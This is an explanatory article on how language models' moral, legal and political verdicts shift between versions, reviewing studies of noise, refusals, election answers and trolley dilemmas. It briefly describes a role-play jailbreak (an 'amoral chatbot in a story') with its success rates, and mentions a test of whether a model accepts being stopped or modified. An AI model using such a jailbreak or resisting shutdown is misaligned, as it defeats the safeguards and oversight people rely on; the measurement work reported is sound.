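# How Language Models' Moral, Legal and Policy Verdicts Change Between Versions

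## How a model's answers can change, and how the change is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts existing text well, and then train it further to answer questions. People ask products built this way, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, what is right, what the law allows and which policy is better. A verdict is a model's answer to such a question, whether it is a yes or no, a score or a division of blame. Developers keep changing their models, so the same question can get different verdicts in different months.

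Suppose a woman using the free version of ChatGPT types this on October 20, 2026: "My sister told me in confidence that she is leaving her husband. He asked me about it and I lied. Was I wrong?" The reply is yes. On November 3 she asks again in the same words, and the reply is no. This exchange is invented, but on October 29 OpenAI did replace GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version, with a newer version under the same name. Two answers are not enough to show whether the update changed the verdict. Most of what follows explains why, and what evidence would be enough.

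### The GPT-6 Luna update

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Luna to users on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan on October 8, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The October 29 update was meant to make replies shorter and less flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, which cited the company's notes. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans get the new version only after they use up their allowance of the main model.

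OpenAI also compared the two versions in an addendum to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Infobae (2026) reported the figures. HealthBench and MentalHealthBench are OpenAI's own sets of test questions on health and mental health, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length on HealthBench (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
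| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The newer version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. The addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's MentalHealthBench score. If the old version's score was about as uncertain, the 3-point gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference, only somewhat more than chance would usually produce.

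These figures show that two measurably different systems ran under the same name within a month, but they don't measure moral verdicts. A model can write shorter replies and do worse on health questions while giving the same verdicts as before on lying to a brother-in-law.

The same name can even refer to different models at the same time. OpenAI had put a GPT-6 Luna into Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming, on September 22, and described the models there as separate from those in the chat product. Two versions of GPT-5.6 Luna had also been in use at once that summer, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August updates, calls them the "July" and "August" versions.

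### Where change can enter

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, up to the date the collection ends. Repeating pretraining is expensive, and developers normally give the new model a different name, so users have a chance of noticing the change.

Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, refuses and judges, is cheaper than pretraining and happens more often. On October 3, 2025, for instance, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and kept the model's name the same. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% drop in replies that fell short of the company's intended standard. OpenAI intended and measured this change, but retraining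 can also change answers that nobody meant to change, as Jerry Kaplan of Stanford and others have found in experiments on small models.

A developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such an edit on January 22, 2026, when the company made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. These edits take effect as soon as the developer deploys them, and users usually do not see the text.

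The serving layer between the user and the model's weights includes routing, filters, reasoning settings, hardware and software. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically between models, and OpenAI later changed which model received sensitive conversations. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and the developer decides how long they may do so. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, the Extended one too. It made a further small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended on February 4. For 25 days, people who chose Extended therefore got less reasoning than before under the same setting name.

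When a model searches the web before answering, its answer depends on the pages it finds that day. Its answer to a question about a disputed law can therefore change because a newspaper published an article overnight, even if the developer has changed nothing. Developers also change how the search works, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026.

Retirement, the withdrawal of a model from use, replaces the whole model at once. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, conversations started with them continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant or a GPT-5.4 model. A user who returned to an old GPT-5.1 discussion of an ethical problem would still have seen the earlier replies, but a different model would have written the next one.

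It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model's answers changed because the company retrained it or because it rewrote the model's instructions. In its May 28, 2026 entry for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI promises better "response style and quality" and replies that are easier to read, but doesn't specify whether it retrained the model, rewrote its instructions or did both. Someone who tests the product by asking it questions sees only the combined effect.

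### Snapshots, aliases and weights

Programmers and researchers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to a model by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point at newer versions without changing the name. Others refer to snapshots, versions whose weights the provider says will not change. Each snapshot has a fixed identifier, often one that contains a date, so it is the better choice for a researcher who wants to ask the same thing twice. Using the API does not by itself prevent changes, since OpenAI applied the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant there as well as in ChatGPT. Even a snapshot can give different answers, because the provider's promise covers the weights but not necessarily the serving layer.

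Only the developer has the weights of a closed model, so everyone else has to trust its promise not to change them. Anyone can download open weights and keep them. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. A person who saved a copy then can run the same file years later and ask it a question on their own machine, with their own system prompt and no search.

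The difference also limits how an outsider can look for change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two methods. One tracks a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text. This method is sensitive but requires access to the weights. The other poses questions and classifies the answers. It works on any model that can be queried, so it is the only one of the two that outsiders can use on a closed product like GPT-6 Luna. Kaplan points out that asking the model whether it has changed does not help, because the same altered weights produce its description of itself.

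### Telling drift from noise

Language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, so an unchanged system can give two different verdicts on an identical prompt. This run-to-run noise is much larger than one might expect. Verdict drift is a change over time in the verdicts given to the same question, beyond what run-to-run noise would produce.

Let the old version answer yes with probability p and the new one with probability q, and let each answer come from a fresh conversation, so that one answer does not influence another. An answer from the old version and an answer from the new one disagree if the old one is yes and the new one no, or the other way round:

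p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two answers from the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the new version with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is the disagreement to expect within a version:

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the within-version figure from the across-version figure leaves p² − 2pq + q², or (p − q)². The extra disagreement that drift causes is therefore the square of the shift, which is smaller than the shift itself because the shift is less than one.

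Suppose the October 7 version answers yes to the question about the lie to the brother-in-law 70% of the time, and the October 29 version does so 55% of the time. (These shares are invented too.) Two answers from different versions then disagree 0.70 + 0.55 − 2 × 0.385 = 48% of the time. Two answers from the same version disagree 0.21 + 0.2475 = 45.75% of the time, averaged across the two versions. Most people would call a 15-point shift a real change in a moral view, but it adds only 2.25 points of disagreement.

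The woman who got two answers would have had a 42% chance of seeing the verdict change between October 20 and November 3 even if OpenAI had not updated the model. With the update, the chance was 48%, so her two answers are almost no evidence of whether the model changed. Comparing two answers can even mislead. If the update had instead raised the share of yes answers from 70% to 85%, also a shift of 15 points, her chance of seeing a changed verdict would have been 36%, lower than with no update.

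A more reliable way to compare two versions is to ask each the same question many times and compare how often they give a particular answer. If the true rates are 70% and 55%, the difference is 15 percentage points. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is also about 15 points. With 100 runs of each, it is just under 7 points. Detecting a shift of this size on a single question four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly 160 runs of each version.

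Detecting a change takes many answers per question only when a model is undecided. If an update moves a question from 98% yes to 2% yes, answers from the two versions disagree 96% of the time and answers within a version about 4% of the time, so one answer from each version is nearly enough. Shares of yes answers also have to be compared question by question. If one question moves from 70% to 55% yes and another from 55% to 70%, the average stays at 62.5%, and a study that reports only the average will find no drift even though the shares for both questions changed.

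### The null test

The formula requires the within-version disagreement, which can only be found by measuring it. Kaplan calls the procedure a null test. It takes two independent samples of answers from the same model, treats them as if they came from different versions, and measures the difference between them. That difference should be about zero, and any deviation from zero is noise. He compares the test to checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice. He borrowed the method from his earlier work on whether cheaper ways of running a model degrade its output.

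Without such a test, a reported change is hard to interpret. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The model's answers vary from run to run, and if another AI model classifies them, as is now common, that second model also makes mistakes. The rate might therefore have "doubled" even if the model had not changed. He credits Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the closest published counterpart to such a test. They reported that the same version gave conflicting answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. He thinks no study that has tracked deployed models from the outside reports the smallest change it could have detected.

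The margin of error matters as much for findings of stability as for findings of drift, because a finding of no change means little without it. In the example above, a researcher who ran each version 20 times and got identical shares could not rule out a shift of nearly 30 points in either direction.

A study also overstates its precision if it counts several wordings of one question as independent samples, because the answers to them tend to be similar. For two of his sets of questions, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and put each in six wordings, which gives 180 prompts, but he treats only the 30 questions as independent units in his statistics.

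Timing is also a problem with a closed product. Both samples for a null test have to come from the same version, so researchers have to collect them close together, before the developer changes anything. Once the October 7 version of Luna was no longer in ChatGPT, nobody outside OpenAI could measure through the product how noisy that version had been.

### Why refusals are counted apart

A model may also decline to give a verdict, and the way a study counts refusals can reverse its result. Suppose 100 runs of the old version give 70 yes and 30 no, and 100 runs of the new version give 55 yes, 15 no and 30 refusals. If the researcher counts refusals as no, agreement falls from 70% to 55%. If the researcher drops the refusals, agreement rises from 70% to 79%. The study needs to report all three shares to show that the new version answered less often but said yes in a larger share of its answers.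 The formula for p and q applies to yes and no answers, so a change in refusals has to be reported separately.

Kaplan's scoring shows that the right way to group answers depends on the purpose. His test of whether a model accepts being stopped or modified counts only plain acceptance as the good outcome and groups conditional acceptance with refusal. That is reasonable for a safety test that measures how often a model falls short, but grouping verdicts this way would hide the difference between "no" and "I would rather not say". A request that returns a technical error is a separate case and counts as missing data.

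### How far verdicts move when the model stays the same

Two studies from 2026 kept the models fixed and varied how the questions were asked, so their results give some scale for judging the effect of an update. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers then had another model rewrite each story without altering the underlying conflict, and counted how often each of the four models gave a verdict different from its most common one in three runs of the original.

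Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a detail about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Repeating the identical question changed the verdict 4–13% of the time, so most of that 7.5% is probably noise. Retelling the story from another point of view, for example in the third person with the narrator as "the main person", flipped 24.3%, which is more than noise explains. The flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had blamed no one.

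The protocol, meaning the instructions around the story, had the largest effect on verdicts. When the researchers changed whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, or where the instructions appeared, verdicts under the structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Across three protocols, one of which had no instructions, only 35.7% of cases kept the same verdict. Both figures probably overstate the instability, because the researchers balanced the 1,200 texts in this part across the kinds of verdict, which gave the unstable no-blame cases extra weight. In the protocol without instructions, another model also had to sort free-form advice into the five categories, and two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on only 66.1% of them. Even so, a researcher who tested one version with the verdict first and the next with the explanation first could easily mistake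 the protocol's effect for drift.

The reasoning setting seems to matter less. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, running each scenario three times in instant mode and three times with the provider's light reasoning setting, on unchanged weights. The majority verdict changed between modes on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of these changes must also be noise, because verdicts differed across the three runs within a single mode on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. With 100 scenarios, the true rate behind the 9% could plausibly be anything from 4% to 15%.

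The amount of "light reasoning" also varied widely between models. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question, while Qwen used 2,639, and Gemini did a minimal amount of reasoning even in the "instant" condition. The effect for Claude may therefore be small because it did so little extra reasoning. Madur's comparison doesn't show whether longer reasoning would change Claude's verdicts. Reasoning length is the kind of setting that OpenAI adjusted three times in under a month at the start of 2026.

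## Opinion and election questions re-asked from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early comparison of model versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI offered programmers March and June snapshots of each. Chen and colleagues gave all four snapshots the same tasks. They used the default system prompt and a temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) close to zero. One task was a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls.

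GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. When asked about the future importance of the United States in the world, the March version chose the option that it would become less important. The June version called the question subjective and replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

These percentages measure how often GPT-4 gave an opinion and show very little about whether its opinions changed. GPT-4 answered about 1,470 questions in March and about 333 in June, and the 333 are unlikely to be a random sample of the survey. Even if all 333 answers matched the March ones, its opinions on the other questions might have changed.

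GPT-3.5's results are more informative because it answered almost every question in both months. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed. Answers also differed between repeated runs of the same version, 2.8% of the time for March and 7.0% for June. This run-to-run noise accounts for about 5 of the 27 percentage points, leaving 22 that it doesn't explain.

Extra disagreement on a single question can't exceed 100%, so an average of 22% means that GPT-3.5's answers shifted on at least 22% of the questions, and on more if some shifted only partway. The share of questions it answered rose by only about 2%, so changes in refusals can explain little of this shift. Over the same three months, another OpenAI model largely stopped giving opinions.

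Chen and colleagues also wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 and then 8, a difference that could be due to chance. They then added a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions, by asking the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78 questions in March and 31 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100 and 96. GPT-4's average reply to the questions without the jailbreak also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the June version stopped explaining its refusals.

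### Changed behaviour and changed ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton disputed many readers' view that the paper proved GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come from pretraining, and later training can bring them out or suppress them, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect behaviour to vary a lot while capabilities stay about the same. They found no evidence in the paper that GPT-4 had lost capabilities.

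The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version had put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% of the March programs.

This objection is weaker for verdicts than for programming. There is no answer key for whether a tax is fair, so researchers can't show that a model was capable of a better answer than the one it gave. They can measure only what the model writes, which is also all that the person asking receives.

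The share of opinion questions GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% in the March version to 22.1% in the June version, and some of this drop may reflect a general decline in following instructions. Chen and colleagues had added the instruction "Pick the best single option" to each question. When they separately asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, because it kept capitalizing the first letter. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the newer versions needed slightly different prompts to show the same capability, so the June version could presumably still pick an option in an opinion poll if asked in the right way.

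### Left–right scores

Some researchers combine a model's answers into a single political position. In *“Turning right”?*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 tests on several versions of ChatGPT using an adapted Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They estimated how much the results could vary by chance with bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the results and recalculating the average. The newer versions still scored in the libertarian-left quarter, but significantly further to the right than the older ones.

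ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* reports that the older versions included the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, and that the shift was most visible in the November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The relevant comparison for drift is between the June and November snapshots of GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 is a different model. A statistically significant result means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With more than 3,000 tests, even a shift too small for any user to notice could be statistically significant.

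A model can also shift to the right on such a test without coming to prefer right-wing policies. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about general principles, with their answers on real Swiss referendums, which put a specific bill with budget consequences to a vote. The models agreed more with left-wing parties on Smartvote and more with the centre-right on the referendums.

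Barmettler favours the explanation that left-wing parties recommend voting for change more often than other parties. A model that rejects more proposals of every kind once it sees the trade-offs will then agree more often with the centre-right, even if it has no preference between left and right. Grok and Mistral did reject left-wing and right-wing proposals at similar rates. An update that makes a model more cautious about change would therefore probably register as a move to the right on a referendum-style test. Liu and colleagues' test uses abstract statements rather than bills, so this explanation doesn't directly apply, but their result still depends on the choice of questionnaire.

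### Twelve models during the 2024 election

Two snapshots can show that a model's answers changed but not when. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT whether they are eligible to vote in a primary. The answer may differ from last month's, and a scholar later studying how such answers affected voting cannot recover them. Carnegie therefore recommends asking models a wide range of questions daily or weekly.

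For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put the same 573 questions to 12 models, most of them every day, from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They asked each question plainly and in 21 variations, such as adding "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", which made 12,606 prompts. The queries cost $33,482, not counting free credits from OpenAI and Google.

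The correct answer to an election question can change during the campaign. If a model names a different favourite in September than in August, the reason may be an update to the model or the campaign itself. To separate the two, Cen and colleagues sorted their questions in advance. They call 158 of them endogenous, meaning that the campaign should not affect the answers. These include when the election takes place and what the debate over healthcare was about before 2024. The other 415, called exogenous, concern things that can change during a campaign, such as who will win and which candidate voters trust on the economy.

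A lasting change in the answers to endogenous questions therefore suggests that the model changed, while a change confined to exogenous questions could come from the campaign. Each week the researchers also asked 32 baseline questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. If those answers also changed, the developer had probably updated the whole system rather than just one part, such as a safeguard for election topics.

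The researchers had a second way to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Eight of the 12 models had no internet access, so news could reach them only if the developer changed something. Even a change in their answers about the likely winner can't be a reaction to that morning's polls. The other four could search the web. One was a Perplexity model, and the other three were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro with a Google search tool attached. Those three also ran without search, so the researchers could compare the same model with and without access to the news.

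Without search, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave much the same answer on many dates when asked whom voters trusted on the economy. It said 40% trusted the Democratic candidate and 35% the Republican, and named neither. With search, it reported in the days before September 15 that polls favoured Kamala Harris. In the following days it sometimes gave Harris a clear lead and sometimes said that voters were split. The answer with search changed several times without any update to Gemini.

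### How the study measured change

Most of the replies were free text, so Cen and colleagues couldn't simply count changed answers. They used another program to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, in which texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each model and question they averaged the embeddings over the whole period and measured how far each day's reply was from that average. The measure is the cosine distance between the two lists u and v:

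1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In the researchers' plot of the distance by date, an update that permanently changed many replies appeared as a step.

This method covers thousands of questions at once, but it has two weaknesses for tracking verdicts. It registers any change in the text, including a new opening phrase, and doesn't show whether a yes became a no. It can also miss a change near the middle of the period, which for this study would be mid-September. If a model gives one reply for the first half and another for the second, both are about equally far from the average, so the plot stays flat.

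### Steps in September and October

Cen and colleagues report both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. The abrupt shifts occurred on September 3, September 24 and October 2.

The October step appeared only for GPT-4o, which the researchers had called by its alias. OpenAI caused the step when it switched that alias from the May version of the model to the August version between October 2 and 3.

The September 3 step is harder to explain. Several Claude and GPT models changed that day, while Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The change was prominent in predictions and exit-poll questions but absent from some other categories, such as questions about the election process. The researchers had used a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should rule out new weights for that model. It would also be odd for two competing companies to change their models on the same day. A change in the researchers' own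 software could have affected several models at once, and the study's Perplexity model did switch to a different version on September 3. This is only a guess, and we would still need to explain why Gemini showed no step. Cen and colleagues found no clear reason for the September 24 step either.

The examples show only mild changes. Before September 3, when asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that nobody could predict this accurately and that Harris was not currently the nominee. Afterwards it apologized, declined to predict, and added that the nominations of Harris and Donald Trump were unconfirmed. Both replies are refusals, so the change in embedding does not reflect a change in verdict, if there was one.

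On September 23, the same model described Harris's rating as net unfavourable when commenting on its forecast of her exit-poll ratings. A day later, it referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception". In another case, Claude declined on September 24 to predict the vote by income. On September 25 it still declined, but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican.

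Cen and colleagues also found day-to-day variation in replies that they could not explain. They had set the temperature to zero for the models without search, which should remove the randomness in choosing each piece of text. The replies still varied, more for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku. It is therefore a mistake to treat a single reply at temperature zero as the model's fixed answer.

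Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search appeared to avoid the abrupt changes seen in the version without search only because many of its replies contained no answer. To save money, the researchers had cut off all replies after 128 tokens, and the version with search often restated the question first and reached the limit before answering. An abrupt change in GPT-4o with search in mid-October may have the same cause, since more of its replies broke off early from about that time.

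The questions closest to verdicts asked which candidate best fit each of 27 descriptions, such as most honest, competent or divisive. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each reply favoured Trump, Harris or Joe Biden. Cen and colleagues compared scores up to August 5, the date they give for Harris's nomination, with scores after it. Biden's relative score fell on every trait except "incompetent". Harris's rose considerably for "honest" but fell for "ethical".

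This doesn't show that the models' assessment of Harris changed, because the averages combine models with and without search and so include the effect of the news. The researchers also excluded replies scored as "other" or "unsure" before calculating each candidate's share, and those made up more than 40% of the total on every trait. Harris's share for "honest" could therefore rise simply because a model stopped naming Biden and began to refuse. Cen and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't show what the nomination caused.

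These results cover only models accessed through an API. The researchers left out ChatGPT and similar products because of usage limits and because earlier chats could have influenced the answers. They note that these products often behave differently, so the changes voters saw may differ from those the study found.

### Weekly questions up to 2026

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, using the same 200 questions each week on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right overall, and further for some topics and models. These shifts often coincided with new releases. The answers also became less certain, with more hedging.

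The drift and the hedging may be the same change. In an invented example, one version gives 40 left-leaning answers, 10 right-leaning answers and 150 neutral ones. If a left-leaning answer counts as −1 and a right-leaning one as +1, the average is −30/200, or −0.15. The next version hedges on half the questions where the first one took a side, so it gives 20 left-leaning answers, 5 right-leaning ones and 175 neutral ones, and its average is −0.075. The score has moved to the right even though the new version gives fewer right-leaning answers. As with refusals, counting each type of answer separately would show whether the model had shifted to the right or hedged more.

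Other evidence suggests that any political shift has been limited. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that seven chatbots tested with political quizzes had not, apart from Grok, changed significantly in response to the new politics in Washington. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, also found fairly stable scores over 30 days, except when the service behind a chatbot changed. These results are compatible with the drift over 36 weeks that Nogueira and colleagues call small. A quiz that sorts chatbots into broad political positions can easily miss a shift of that size.

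Such results would be easier to compare if researchers used the same procedure, and *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Under it, researchers refer to each version by its dated identifier, ask the questionnaire in several wordings, and test statistically for both bias within a version and drift between versions. They also check whether different questionnaires give related results, and how much the results depend on telling the model to play a role, such as a conservative.

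Using several wordings and questionnaires addresses the problem Barmettler found, because a shift that appears with only one wording or questionnaire is probably not a general change in political views. Aksoy and colleagues tried the procedure on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and found that biases persisted across updates but also changed. Dated identifiers show which version gave each answer, but not what someone using an alias or the ChatGPT website experienced between two releases. The October 2024 change to GPT-4o reached people through an alias or the website.

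### Political consistency by release

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 treat comparable subjects on the left and the right the same way. They made 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to describe each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, with five wordings of each request, which gave 1,000 pairs of replies per model.

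The political consistency score is the average of two measures. For sentiment consistency, GPT-5.5 compares the two replies in a pair for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words or caveats that appear on one side only. For helpfulness consistency, GPT-5.5 rates each reply separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. This measure is the average of those ratings, so its name is misleading. A model that refused every request would be perfectly consistent but would score zero on it.

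The table gives the results for a selection of releases.

| Model | Political consistency (average) | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8% | 53.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.2% | 66.8% | 27.6% |
| o3 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% | 72.3% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
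| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5% | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 62.5% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 85.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 72.8% | 40.5% |

OpenAI's scores rose to 64.7% with GPT-5, fell to 43.0% with GPT-5.2 and recovered to 57.2% with GPT-5.5, so newer releases were not reliably more consistent than older ones. Most of the change was in helpfulness (how readily the models argued a political case on request) rather than sentiment consistency (how evenly they framed the two sides). Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, helpfulness fell by 36 points and sentiment consistency by about 7, so helpfulness accounts for roughly five-sixths of the drop in the average. It accounts for about nine-tenths of the recovery from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

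Claude 3 Opus is the extreme case, with the highest sentiment score of the commercial releases tested and the lowest helpfulness score. It treated the two sides fairly evenly but did little of what the user asked. The average can also stay almost the same when both scores change. When Phan and colleagues added the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website to Claude Opus 4.7, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, but the average only went from 51.8% to 51.6%.

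The exact percentages depend on which model scores the replies. GPT-5.5's average ranged from 46.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge to 57.6% with Claude Opus 4.7. The table uses GPT-5.5 as the judge for every release, which makes the releases easier to compare but means GPT-5.5 also graded itself. The 1,000 pairs of replies cover only 50 pairs of subjects, so a gap as small as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o isn't evidence of a real difference.

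These scores don't measure a model's own opinions, because the prompt assigns the side it must argue. To test opinions, Phan and colleagues asked models which of two US policies they would prefer, using pairs drawn from 136 proposals. They placed the results on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, based on choices another model made while simulating each politician. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0. Claude sometimes refused to choose, and the researchers counted each refusal as an even split between the two policies, which probably moved its score towards the middle. They left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused too often.

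They also retrained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to make it more helpful and more balanced in its framing. Its political consistency rose from 36.3% to 78.3%. The training did not reward any particular choice between policies, but the model's position on the policy axis moved from −8.1 to −5.0.

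## Trolley dilemmas put to successive OpenAI models

In the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, which Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1976, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

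Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone, and a simple utilitarian would answer yes to both dilemmas because one death is better than five. Deontologists hold that people have rights nobody may violate, even for a better outcome, so they can refuse to push the man. Many people say they would pull the lever but not push the man. Researchers who put these dilemmas to language models usually count a yes as the utilitarian answer.

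On December 14, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They tried several wordings and started a new conversation for each. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others. The changes in wording may have caused the contradiction, but so may random variation between runs.

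### GPT-4o and o1-mini

Two of the same researchers later asked whether newer OpenAI models had become more utilitarian. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, with o1-mini, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before it replies. The study drew on psychologist Joshua Greene's argument that people reach utilitarian judgments through deliberation, while deontological judgments depend more on emotion. A model that deliberates more might therefore give more utilitarian answers.

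The researchers sent each model 1,000 separate requests per dilemma through the API, using dated snapshots and default settings. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" They asked the model to reply with only a yes or no and the number of people who would die, using the number to check that it had understood the dilemma. The footbridge prompt had the same form. The researchers counted outright refusals separately from replies that discussed the dilemma without choosing.

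| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Gaps of 58 and 40 points are too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Pfeffer and colleagues call the result a utilitarian turn and conclude that a model's moral reasoning can shift markedly with each new version. They acknowledge that they tested only one wording of each dilemma and only OpenAI's models.

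The size of the gap depends on whether replies without a verdict are counted. Among GPT-4o's clear yes or no answers to the trolley problem, 57% were yes, which narrows the gap with o1-mini from 58 points to about 43. On the footbridge problem, excluding replies without a verdict has the opposite effect. Leaving out o1-mini's refusals, which the researchers attribute to restrictions on violent content, raises its share of yes answers from 40% to 60%.

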